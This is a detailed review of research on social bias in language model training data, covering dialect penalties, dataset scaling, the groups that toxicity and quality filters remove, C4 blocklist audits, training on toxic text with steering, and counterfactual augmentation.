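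Removing any of the tested sources from Dolma, even computer code, raised the score in one category, stereotypes about physical appearance. This may also be due to chance, since it's hard to see why training a model on less code would make it more prejudiced about people's looks.

One change is too large to dismiss as chance. Keeping only the most educational 3 per cent of DCLM-Baseline lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 7.15 points, about four times the standard deviation of a difference. This is the study's best evidence that the choice of text can change a model's bias score. But the StereoSet score fell by only 1.95 points, which could be chance, and the experiment can't show which feature of the educational pages mattered. They may contain fewer stereotypes, or just fewer sentences like those in CrowS-Pairs.

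### Does debiasing have to happen in pretraining?

Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers have to tackle bias during pretraining and can't leave it to post-training. Their results support part of this conclusion, since stereotyped preferences formed in pretraining and the models' ordinary post-training left most of them in place. But the study didn't compare methods for removing bias at the two stages, and most of its changes to the pretraining data had little or inconsistent effect.

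The models were also small. The largest had 13 billion parameters, and those in the recipe experiment and the internal tests had between 1 and 1.5 billion. Larger models may respond differently to post-training.

The choice of test matters even more, because both tests measure a preference between two ready-made sentences, while post-training mostly changes how a model answers people. The researchers also tried BBQ, the multiple-choice test, but the smaller models kept choosing the same answer letter whatever the question was. That pushed their bias scores towards zero and made the scores hard to interpret.

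In stories, by contrast, characters were more likely to be women after post-training. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested the base version of an OLMo 3 model with 7 billion parameters and the versions produced by three successive stages of post-training. They had each version write about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't specify gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 after the second and 3.14 after the third. If a base model wrote about women in half its stories, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would mean that 76 per cent were about women.

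Post-training thus had a large effect that readers would notice. Some of the first jump may come from the prompt, because a base model can't follow instructions, so the researchers had to give it the opening of a story to continue. The final model wrote about women more often than American workforce figures would justify in all but the most male-dominated jobs, but carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women. Post-training raised the share of women across occupations and left the order of the occupations largely intact, which fits with Yahia and colleagues' finding that the underlying associations survive.

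Gadhia and colleagues also searched the example answers from the first stage of post-training for a cause. Female words were only 7.7 per cent more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. A prediction based on those mentions would have got the direction of the change wrong. Counts worked fairly well for CLIP but not here, and the reason is still unknown.

### Causes besides the amount of text

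A group can also fare badly because of how a model processes the group's language. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) traced African American English through the stages of building and using a model, using pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in the dialect and one in standard American English.

The first difference appears in the tokenizer, which may keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into three pieces. Across the tokenizers in the study, text in the dialect needed 0.07 more tokens per word on average. To test whether this caused the models' worse performance, Yang fed nine models their text one character at a time, so that both versions were split the same way. The gap in accuracy on reasoning problems grew in five models and shrank in four. So the way the tokenizer splits a question is not the main reason for the gap when a model is answering. But the models were trained on text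 split in the usual way, so the test can't rule out an effect during training.

Yang next examined what base models would learn from each text by calculating the direction in which a training step on it would adjust the model's internal numbers. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity between dialect and standard versions of the same problem was only 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. Deleting 15 per cent of the characters from a standard text changed the direction about as much as changing the dialect did.

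The dialect was also harder for the models to predict. The average penalty per token, the −ln *p* of pretraining, was 0.56 higher, so the models gave a typical next token a little over half the probability they would have given it in standard English.

Post-training on the scores of reward models wouldn't reliably close this gap, because the scores were inconsistent. Yang tested ten of these models, which score answers so that training can favour the better ones. They gave slightly higher scores to standard English in problems about algorithms, but to the dialect in problems about logic and planning. When Yang tested them on single words with no context, they gave higher scores to words found only in dialect texts.

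Rewriting a problem in the dialect lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points. Adding typing errors to the standard version, or translating it into another language, lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 1.23 points.

Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every step. The study finds a difference at each step, but Yang trained no models and couldn't measure how much each one contributes. Scarcity may still explain several of these differences, because a dialect that is rare in the training text will be harder to predict, and tokenizers also learn their pieces from text in which it is rare. The study does show that replacing the tokenizer at the end will not repair what the model has already learned. It measures a loss of accuracy, which is a different harm from the stereotypes about dialect speakers that Hofmann and colleagues found.

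### Do larger datasets dilute prejudice?

Adding pages to a dataset dilutes its prejudice only if the new pages are less skewed than the old ones. If 80 per cent of the nurses in a corpus are women and a developer adds ten times as much text with the same proportion, the model will still learn 80 per cent.

The early evidence came from two collections of captioned images released by LAION, one of 400 million images and one of 2 billion. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane and Prabhu, 2023) compared the captions using a hate speech detector and found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12 per cent higher in the larger collection. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and Han, 2023) tested models trained on each collection. Those trained on the larger one were twice as likely to match Black women's faces to the word "criminal" and five times as likely to match Black men's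 faces to it.

A fuller study the next year, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), found that the effect of more training data depended partly on the size of the model. It tested 14 versions of CLIP on 597 portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts. Each model divided its probability among eight labels, including "human being", "criminal" and the names of several apes. Training on 2 billion images instead of 400 million raised the probability of "criminal" in the larger models by 65 per cent for Black men and 69 per cent for Latino men, but lowered it in the smaller models by 20 and 47 per cent respectively. More data also made the models better at choosing "human being" and less likely to choose an ape.

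So training on more data did not consistently make models more prejudiced or less so. The contrast between large and small models also rests on few cases, because only three of the designs were trained on both datasets, and only one of those was the larger kind. The datasets differed in more than size, as the makers of the larger one had drawn on more of Common Crawl and changed how closely a caption had to match its picture.

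A larger dataset can also teach a model prejudices that a smaller one has too few examples to teach. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied the snap judgements that people make about someone's character from their face. The larger the dataset a CLIP model was trained on, the more its pattern of judgements resembled people's.

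For text, we can compare checkpoints of the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters. After the early rise, the model then trained on almost 14 times as much text as it had before, and its CrowS-Pairs score rose from 58.1 to 59.7.

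## Filtering web text and checking what was removed

Adding text to a corpus does not reliably make it less prejudiced, so developers also remove text. Every filter misses some harmful text, which may affect a model's answers, and removes some harmless text by mistake. These mistaken removals are easy to overlook because few people look at the pages a filter discards.

### How filters decide

A blocklist filter removes any page that contains a listed word or comes from a listed site. It takes little computing power and is easy to check, but it ignores context. A list that includes "sex" removes sex education along with pornography, and it misses cruelty expressed in polite words.

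A toxicity classifier is a program trained on examples that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. It scores each new piece of text for abuse between 0 and 1, and developers remove whatever scores above a threshold. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues used two such classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual content, to clean the open corpus described in *Dolma* (2024).

At a threshold of 0.4, the team's classifiers removed 5.5 to 7.3 per cent of the text, and at 0.0004 they removed 29.1 to 34.9 per cent. Small models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better on ordinary benchmarks, but the team chose 0.4 because the stricter setting would have left too little text. The choice of threshold can therefore depend on how much text a developer can spare, as well as on what the developer considers hateful.

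Developers can also fix the share of text to remove. *Apertus*, which presents a multilingual model, removed the 5 per cent of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. If only 1 per cent of the documents in a language are abusive, at least four fifths of those removed are harmless, and if 10 per cent are abusive, at least half of the abusive documents stay in. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for post-training data, uses two score thresholds instead. In its example settings, it accepts text that scores below 0.1, rejects text above 0.5, and can send anything in between to a language model for a second check.

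The amount of text removed at a time also matters. Soldaini and colleagues removed single sentences from web pages, but they left 26,123 whole forums out of the Reddit part of their corpus. A page can stop making sense when a sentence is removed from it. If one flagged sentence is enough to remove the whole page, long pages are more likely to be lost. For example, if a classifier wrongly flags one harmless sentence in 1,000, a harmless page of 50 sentences has a 4.9 per cent chance of containing at least one flagged sentence.

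Quality classifiers need no examples of abuse. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the usual method. Developers take equal numbers of good documents and ordinary web pages, convert each one into a list of numbers that represents its content, and train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. They then score the whole corpus and keep, say, the top 10 per cent. For a perfect classifier, the score of a document *x* is:

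s(x) = p_good(x) / [p_good(x) + p_web(x)]

Here *p*_good(*x*) and *p*_web(*x*) are the probabilities of finding such a document in the good set and on the web. Suppose sports reports make up 10 per cent of the good set and 5 per cent of the web, while chemistry lessons make up 1 per cent of the good set and 0.1 per cent of the web. Sports reports score 0.67 and chemistry lessons score 0.91, even though the good set has ten times as many sports reports. A dialect that makes up 0.1 per cent of the web and 0.01 per cent of the good set scores 0.09, even if its speakers write well.

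In the study, stricter filtering usually improved small models' scores on a question-answering test, but it often made them worse at predicting the documents in the good set. This is partly because the classifier mainly removed pages typical of the web's worst text, and the pages that remained did not closely resemble the good set.

The documents chosen as examples of good text affect whose pages a quality filter keeps. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten quality and language filters on websites whose owners describe themselves on an "About" page. One quality classifier used pages linked from Reddit as its examples of good text. Keeping only the top tenth of pages by its scores would keep 43 per cent of game developers' pages. Removing only the bottom tenth would remove 31 per cent of home inspectors' pages.

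The language filters were meant only to identify English, but they tended to give low scores to English pages from Asia, partly because those pages contained foreign names or passages in other languages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that quality filters favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Lucy and colleagues found a weak tendency for pages about less prestigious jobs to score lower, but no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP.

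### A filter in numbers

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 1 per cent are harmful. A minority dialect is used in 1 per cent of the documents, and harmful text is as common in it as elsewhere. A toxicity filter catches 80 per cent of the harmful documents. It also wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless documents outside the dialect and 6 per cent of harmless documents in it.

| Documents | Before | Removed | Left |
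|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmless, in the dialect | 9,900 | 594 | 9,306 |
| Harmless, other | 980,100 | 19,602 | 960,498 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 28,196 | 971,804 |

Of every 100 documents that the filter removes, 72 are harmless, mostly because harmful documents are rare. The corpus has 990,000 harmless documents and 10,000 harmful ones, so a small percentage of the harmless documents is more than a large percentage of the harmful ones. The filter still reduces the harmful share of the corpus from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

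With one filter, the dialect's share of the corpus falls only from 1 per cent to 0.96 per cent. But developers usually run several filters, and Soldaini and colleagues found that their quality, toxicity and duplicate filters overlapped very little in what they removed. If five filters had these error rates and made their mistakes independently, together they would remove 27 per cent of the harmless dialect documents and 10 per cent of the other harmless ones.

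The gaps in real filters can be as large as in the invented one. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators, with the same requests written in several dialects. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6 per cent of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4 per cent in African American English and 43.8 per cent in Chicano English. Its rate was about the same for Indian English as for standard English, and lower for Jamaican English. Another filter missed toxic requests more often when they were in dialect. These filters do not clean training text, but the results show that the size and even the direction of a dialect gap can't be assumed without measuring it.

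### The C4 blocklist

Research on what filters remove from training text began with C4, a corpus that Google made from Common Crawl. Its developers dropped every document that contained a word on a public blocklist, originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist.

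"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" examines documents that a word blocklist removed from C4, a dataset of web text. The researchers sorted 100,000 of these documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientations were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned racial and ethnic groups. The researchers also read a small sample of the removed documents and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22 per cent of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those that mentioned "gay". Most of the sample did contain such material, so the blocklist was often right, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

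To study dialect, Dodge and colleagues used a classifier trained on tweets from places whose racial and ethnic makeup was known. The blocklist had removed 42 per cent of the documents the classifier labelled African American English and 32 per cent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent for White-aligned English. They advised developers not to use blocklists on web text.

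### African American Language after filtering

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 12 open corpora, using the same dialect classifier. The table shows the share of documents in each corpus that are in African American Language, the paper's term for the dialect. It includes C4 before and after blocklist filtering, and two mixes from the Dolmino corpus.

| Corpus | Documents in African American Language (%) |
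|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18 |
| Dolma | 0.12 |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12 |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11 |
| The Pile | 0.08 |
| C4 | 0.07 |
| OpenWebText | 0.03 |
| FineWeb | 0.03 |
| Dolmino, final mix | 0.03 |
| Dolmino, main web mix | 0.02 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01 |
| RedPajama | 0.007 |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational pages only) | 0.0009 |

The highest figure is uncertain. Deas and colleagues estimated it from a sample, with a margin of error of ±0.09 percentage points, and the document counts they list for that sample would give 0.39 per cent. The corpora also draw on different sources, so filtering can't account for every difference between them. The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of C4. The blocklist reduced the number of documents in the dialect from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37 per cent, while the corpus as a whole lost about 8 per cent.

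Even these small shares may be too high. Three native speakers of African American English with a background in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts that the classifier had picked out. They found features of the dialect in 44.7 per cent of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23 per cent of those above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Dodge and colleagues relied on the same classifier, so some of the "African American English" that the blocklist removed from C4 was probably spam.

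The readers also thought that 51 per cent of the C4 texts that did have features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human, and others were adverts in which companies imitated the dialect. The readers considered 28.9 per cent of the texts inappropriate for a model to produce and 24.5 per cent likely to reinforce stereotypes. They agreed fairly well about who was a native speaker but hardly at all about stereotypes, so the stereotype figure is imprecise. About 12 per cent of the texts the classifier picked out shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people talk to a chatbot.

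C4 therefore gives a model little text in the dialect to train on, and much of that text is imitation. Restoring everything the blocklist removed would not fix this, because the readers found inappropriate and stereotyped text even more often among the removed documents.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters, which score text for language, toxicity or quality. In web text from RedPajama-v2, 13 of them gave lower average scores to documents labelled African American Language than to those labelled White mainstream English. Some of that gap may not reflect bias against the dialect. The researchers chose documents to which the dialect classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8. In C4, their readers had found mostly false matches in that range, and a quality filter ought to reject a false match such as a list of search terms. The documents labelled African American Language were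 also shorter on average, and Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all the classifiers they tested gave higher scores to longer pages.

A second test used tweets, song lyrics and transcripts of conversations, which are much more likely to be in the dialect. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest. But such transcripts are rare on the web, so even a filter that scores natural speech highly has little of it to keep.

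### Seven filters and the people they remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and identified eight approaches to harmful text. Developers relied on word blocklists, site blocklists, toxicity classifiers, quality classifiers, trusted sources such as Wikipedia, pages recommended by Reddit users, people who helped select or check text, and internal safety policies. Reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, described no such filtering.

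Later reports tended to give less detail than those from around 2021. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), for example, covers safety filtering of the pretraining data in one paragraph and gives no thresholds or removal rates.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They searched the documents for names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and used Wikidata to find each person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for some minorities in Western ones. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

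| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
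| Quality classifier based on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The blocklists and toxicity classifiers usually removed women at a higher rate than men. The researchers conclude that they always did, but Hatebase removed post-colonial men slightly more often than Western women, and Perspective showed almost no difference. The C4 blocklist mostly matched sexual words. Among the Western women removed by it and the other harm filters, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, and a developer might well want to remove those pages. For men, the occupations most often removed were much the same as the most common ones in the whole sample.

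The quality classifiers had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Women accounted for 21.5 per cent of all mentions before filtering. Calculated from the table, their share would be 21.2 per cent after the C4 blocklist and 24.7 per cent after the OpenWebText classifier. An audit limited to toxicity filters would miss the step that changed the balance most. The test covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so it can't show how filters treat pages about "my sister" or "a nurse".

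Most harmful sentences survived quality filtering. The OpenWebText classifier kept 69.3 per cent of them, compared with 55 per cent of all sentences. The Wikipedia classifier kept 90.5 per cent (the paper's text gives 93.5), compared with 85 per cent of all sentences. Both classifiers therefore raised the share of harmful sentences in the text. "Harmful" here means only that a blocklist or toxicity classifier had flagged the sentence, and those filters often disagreed. For example, profanity-check flagged 35.8 per cent of the sentences that Dolma's classifier did.

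### Would people remove the same text?

A further audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026), compared automatic decisions with human ones. It tested four filters: the C4 blocklist, Hatebase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. It also tested three guardrails, which are programs that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs while people use it.

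The table shows how often five of the seven systems flagged sentences that mentioned certain groups. HateBERT flagged less than 1 per cent of the sentences about any group, and Hatebase flagged sentences about transgender people less often than those about cisgender people (people who are not transgender).

| Group mentioned | C4 blocklist (%) | Dolma's classifier (%) | Llama Guard (%) | MD-Judge (%) | Qwen3Guard (%) |
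|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.3 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Central Americans | 99.3 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |
| Western Europeans | 46.4 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the rates do not show that the blocklist removes three quarters of web text about transgender people. Calculating rates this way can even reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the filters together flag 100 about the first group and 400 about the second. If the blocklist flags 77 of the 100 and 194 of the 400, its rates in the flagged set are 77 and 48.5 per cent.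 In the whole corpus they are 7.7 and 19.4 per cent, so the blocklist removes far more sentences about the second group.

The gaps therefore show which systems react to which kinds of flagged sentence. They are not good evidence for the researchers' broader claim that filters disproportionately remove marginalised groups, though the C4 studies support that claim for some groups.

Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, then read 500 sentences and weighed the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of the sentences a filter had flagged and 91.3 per cent of those a guardrail had flagged. One sentence flagged by Dolma's classifier explained how people scrape off rough skin to examine a wart, and an annotator wanted to keep it for the health information.

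The students agreed with each other on 85 per cent of their decisions, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.46 out of 1. The researchers also deliberately picked many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so 88.5 per cent isn't an error rate for a whole corpus. A high figure is unsurprising, though, because 72 per cent of removals were wrong in the invented example, where the filter caught most of the harmful text.

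The filters also missed text that the guardrails judged unsafe, between 3,921 and 10,800 of 257,210 unflagged sentences. Many of the sentences Llama Guard judged unsafe raised privacy or intellectual property concerns, which none of the four filters was built to detect. MD-Judge classified 2,948 sentences as toxic or as harmful portrayals of groups, which three of the filters do target. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) had found a similar problem in C4, where a classifier labelled 5.75 per cent of documents toxic despite the blocklist. That figure counts a document as toxic if any one sentence is, so false alarms can easily inflate it.

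### What filtering does well

These problems don't make unfiltered web text a better choice. Much of a crawl is spam, pornography or private information that few people would want a model to learn. Deas and colleagues found that the C4 blocklist did remove stereotyped text, and Soldaini and colleagues' content filters improved a small model's benchmark results. Wrongly removing harmless documents also does little damage where good text is plentiful. In the invented example, the filter removes four fifths of the harmful documents and about 2 per cent of the harmless ones. Many developers would accept that trade if the filter did not wrongly remove harmless documents in the dialect at three times the rate.

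Filtering works best against knowledge that a model can get only from particular pages. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats produced models that lacked knowledge of those threats and resisted later attempts to restore it. The paper finds the case for removing toxic text less clear, and suggests that a model needs precise facts to explain a dangerous procedure but not to be rude. A stereotype about nurses is probably more like rudeness, because a model can learn it without seeing any particular page.

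### Before deleting anything

The first check is whether the filter can detect the fault. A toxicity classifier isn't designed to flag "The nurse finished her shift" or a joke about glue.

If deletion does make sense, the developer should first run the filter without removing anything, save its scores, and have people read a random sample of the documents it flags. In the invented example, a sample of 400 flagged documents would give an estimate of 28 per cent harmful, give or take about 4 points. Sorting the flagged documents by subject, as Dodge and colleagues did, may also reveal that a filter meant for pornography is flagging medical advice.

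Finding what the filter missed is harder. Only about two in 1,000 of the remaining documents are harmful, so a random sample would contain almost none. A more efficient check is to run a different kind of filter on the remaining text and have people read what it flags.

The developer should measure false alarms separately for each group that the filter might affect. A random sample of 1,000 documents from the invented corpus would include about ten in the dialect, far too few to tell a 6 per cent error rate from a 2 per cent one. With 1,000 harmless documents in the dialect, the margin of error on the 6 per cent figure is about 1.5 percentage points. Speakers of the dialect should choose or confirm those documents, because automatic labelling may pick out lists of rappers' names instead. The sample must come from the whole corpus, not just from text that some filter has flagged. If filters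 run in sequence, the developer should count what is left after each one, including the quality classifier.

If one group has a much higher error rate, the developer can change the threshold, send borderline documents to people who know the dialect, drop the filter, or label the text and leave it in. Stranisci and Hardmeier note that the developers of Llama 3 detected toxic text without removing it, and used the information at a later stage. Whatever the decision, the developer should keep the removed documents and publish the rules, the thresholds and the removal rate for each group. Outsiders could measure the damage from the C4 blocklist because they had a version of the corpus made without it.

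## Keeping, rewriting or rebalancing biased text

Instead of deleting prejudiced text from a corpus, a developer can keep it, label it, swap the groups it mentions or have a model rewrite the offensive parts. Most of these changes make the corpus look fairer, but to find out whether they make a model fairer, someone has to train one model on the altered text and a similar one on the original.

### What a model loses when toxic text goes

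*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, used models with 1.5 billion parameters. Filtering out toxic text made the models write less of it, but also made them worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects. Worse recognition is a problem for a company that wants its model to moderate a forum. Filters also remove harmless text by mistake.

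Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, the filtered Google corpus. They added enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the text. They kept the amount of C4 the same, so a lack of clean text could not explain why one model did worse than another. They trained each version twice.

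The models then continued 3,000 openings from each of two test sets. ToxiGen contains statements about 13 groups, such as ethnic minorities and disabled people, and RealToxicityPrompts contains openings that tend to provoke abuse. Perspective, a toxicity classifier, scored the continuations from 0 to 100. The untreated models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text increased, up to 20 per cent.

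The researchers next tried to make the models less toxic with a written instruction to be respectful, and then with steering, which changes a model's internal numerical values while it writes. They found the direction in which those values shift from harmless to toxic text, then pushed them the opposite way. The last column of the table gives the average penalty per token on ordinary web text, so a higher figure means the model has become worse at predicting language.

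| Pretraining text | Treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Instruction | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
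| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

With the same steering, the model trained partly on 4chan was less toxic than the one trained only on C4. The steered models' toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10 per cent. It increased at higher shares, but stayed below that of the steered C4 model.

Strong steering scores best in the table, but it damages the model. A penalty of 3.23 instead of 2.60 means the model gives a typical next token only about half the probability it did before. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model do similar damage, so comparing those two is fairer. In that comparison, the 4chan model is far better on ToxiGen and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. It is clearly better on both tests only with the gentler treatments.

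Li and colleagues also tried two common forms of post-training. When they trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, adding 10 per cent of 4chan text to the pretraining data lowered the ToxiGen score from 38.9 to 27.5 and the RealToxicityPrompts score from 29.7 to 13.0. When they trained the models on example answers alone, adding the 4chan text lowered the scores by only about two points. So the benefit depends a good deal on how the developer trains the model after pretraining.

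### Why reading abuse might help

The proposed explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal values. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. If the direction for insults overlaps with the one for, say, parts of the body, pushing the model away from insults also makes it worse at anatomy. For a concept *i*, the researchers measure the overlap as:

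E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all other concepts j

Each *v* is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

Researchers trained a toy model to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in its training data overlapped more with the others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples of them. Toxicity might be a similarly rare pattern in a corpus like C4, where abuse is scarce.

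The evidence from the language models themselves is less direct. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens. The classifiers were on average about one percentage point more accurate in a model trained on 25 per cent 4chan text than in one trained only on C4. The 4chan model also had more heads with very high accuracy, which matters more here because steering used only the 30 most accurate heads. These results show that toxicity was easier to detect from the 4chan model's activity, but the researchers did not measure how much it overlapped with other concepts in the language models.

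Li and colleagues overstate their findings when they say they give "a definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic text. Olmo 3's corpus is almost 300 times the size of their C4 sample, and a corpus that large may contain plenty of abuse even after filtering. They also say that developers should find the best share of toxic text by experiment. Perspective scores mainly for rudeness, so a model could improve on these tests and still portray every nurse as a woman. And anyone who downloads the untreated model gets one that is more toxic than if the developer had left 4chan out.

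Labelling is a less drastic way to keep toxic text. In 2023, Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed two methods that add a toxicity score or a short note to each training text. The finished model is then given a text labelled harmless to continue. In tests by Li and colleagues, these methods roughly halved the untreated C4 model's ToxiGen score, to 22.0 and 19.0, but lowered its RealToxicityPrompts score by less than three points.

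### Choosing cleaner sources

Another option is to take more text from sources with editors. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, an older type of model that fills in blanks, on Common Crawl text, Wikipedia, or both. They used four model sizes, from 11 to 110 million parameters.

In one test, the models completed sentences such as "Muslim people are …" for about 50 groups, and a classifier measured how negative the completions were. Models trained on Common Crawl gave the most negative completions, those trained on Wikipedia gave the least negative, and those trained on both fell in between. Larger models generally gave more negative completions.

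The other test compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences about 28 occupations. The gaps were slightly wider in the larger Wikipedia models than in the smaller ones, but seemed to narrow with size in the Common Crawl models. Editors remove abuse from Wikipedia, but most of its biographies are about men. In a direct comparison of the two sources, male pronouns were more strongly tied to "professor" and "teacher" in Wikipedia. Female pronouns were more strongly tied to "nurse" in Common Crawl, so neither source was fairer for every occupation.

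The paper describes the first result as greater toxicity, but the classifier measured negative sentiment. It counted the Wikipedia models' "injured" and "wounded" as negative, along with the Common Crawl models' "stupid" and "insane". The models were also trained for only 8,000 steps. The result supports mixing sources and testing for more than one fault, though mixing showed no clear trend in the earlier comparison of 25 data recipes.

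The source also mattered less after Ali and colleagues trained all the models further to detect toxic comments. The larger models wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences, whichever source they had started from. Sentences containing words such as "gay" and "homosexual" still had unusually high error rates, probably because of the examples used in the further training.

### Swapping the groups

Counterfactual augmentation changes the group mentioned in a sentence and keeps the rest the same. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing "He is a software developer" to "She is a software developer". If the corpus includes both sentences, the job no longer predicts the pronoun. The same rule can also produce implausible sentences, such as when it changes "The lady is pregnant" to "The man is pregnant".

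Developers can add the swapped sentence or replace the original with it, and the choice matters. For example, an invented corpus has 200 sentences about nurses, 80 per cent of which use "she", and 700 about engineers, 20 per cent of which use "she". The rest use "he".

| Change to the corpus | "She" in all sentences (%) | "She" for nurses (%) | "She" for engineers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 80 | 20 |
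| Add a swapped copy of every sentence | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Turn a quarter of the "he" sentences into "she" | 50 | 85 | 40 |

Adding a gender-swapped copy of every text and changing some male references to female ones both balance the corpus as a whole. Adding copies breaks the link between job and pronoun, but it doubles the amount of text, and an even split is only one possible reference point. Changing male references to female ones makes the stereotype about nurses worse, because it turns some of the few male nurses into women.

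Words are harder to swap in real sentences than in invented ones. Görge and colleagues tried a plain method, which swaps words from a list, and a careful one, in which a language model picks most of the replacements and checks the result's grammar and facts. The careful method also skips sentences about politics and history. One person judged 100 sentences for each method and type of group. The figures below count a sentence as correct if the method swapped it properly or correctly left it unchanged.

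| Groups swapped | Plain method correct (%) | Careful method correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 40 | 77 |
| Young, middle-aged and old people | 23 | 78 |
| Five religions | 6 | 46 |

Writers use "he" and "she" constantly, even when gender has nothing to do with the subject. They seldom mention someone's age or religion unless it matters, so swapping those words usually spoils the sentence. The careful method avoided many of these errors by changing very little. It altered 2 per cent of the sentences that mentioned age, which reduced the imbalance between age groups by only 6 per cent. Swapping also requires pairs of words, and dialects have no such pairs.

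### What the swaps did to models

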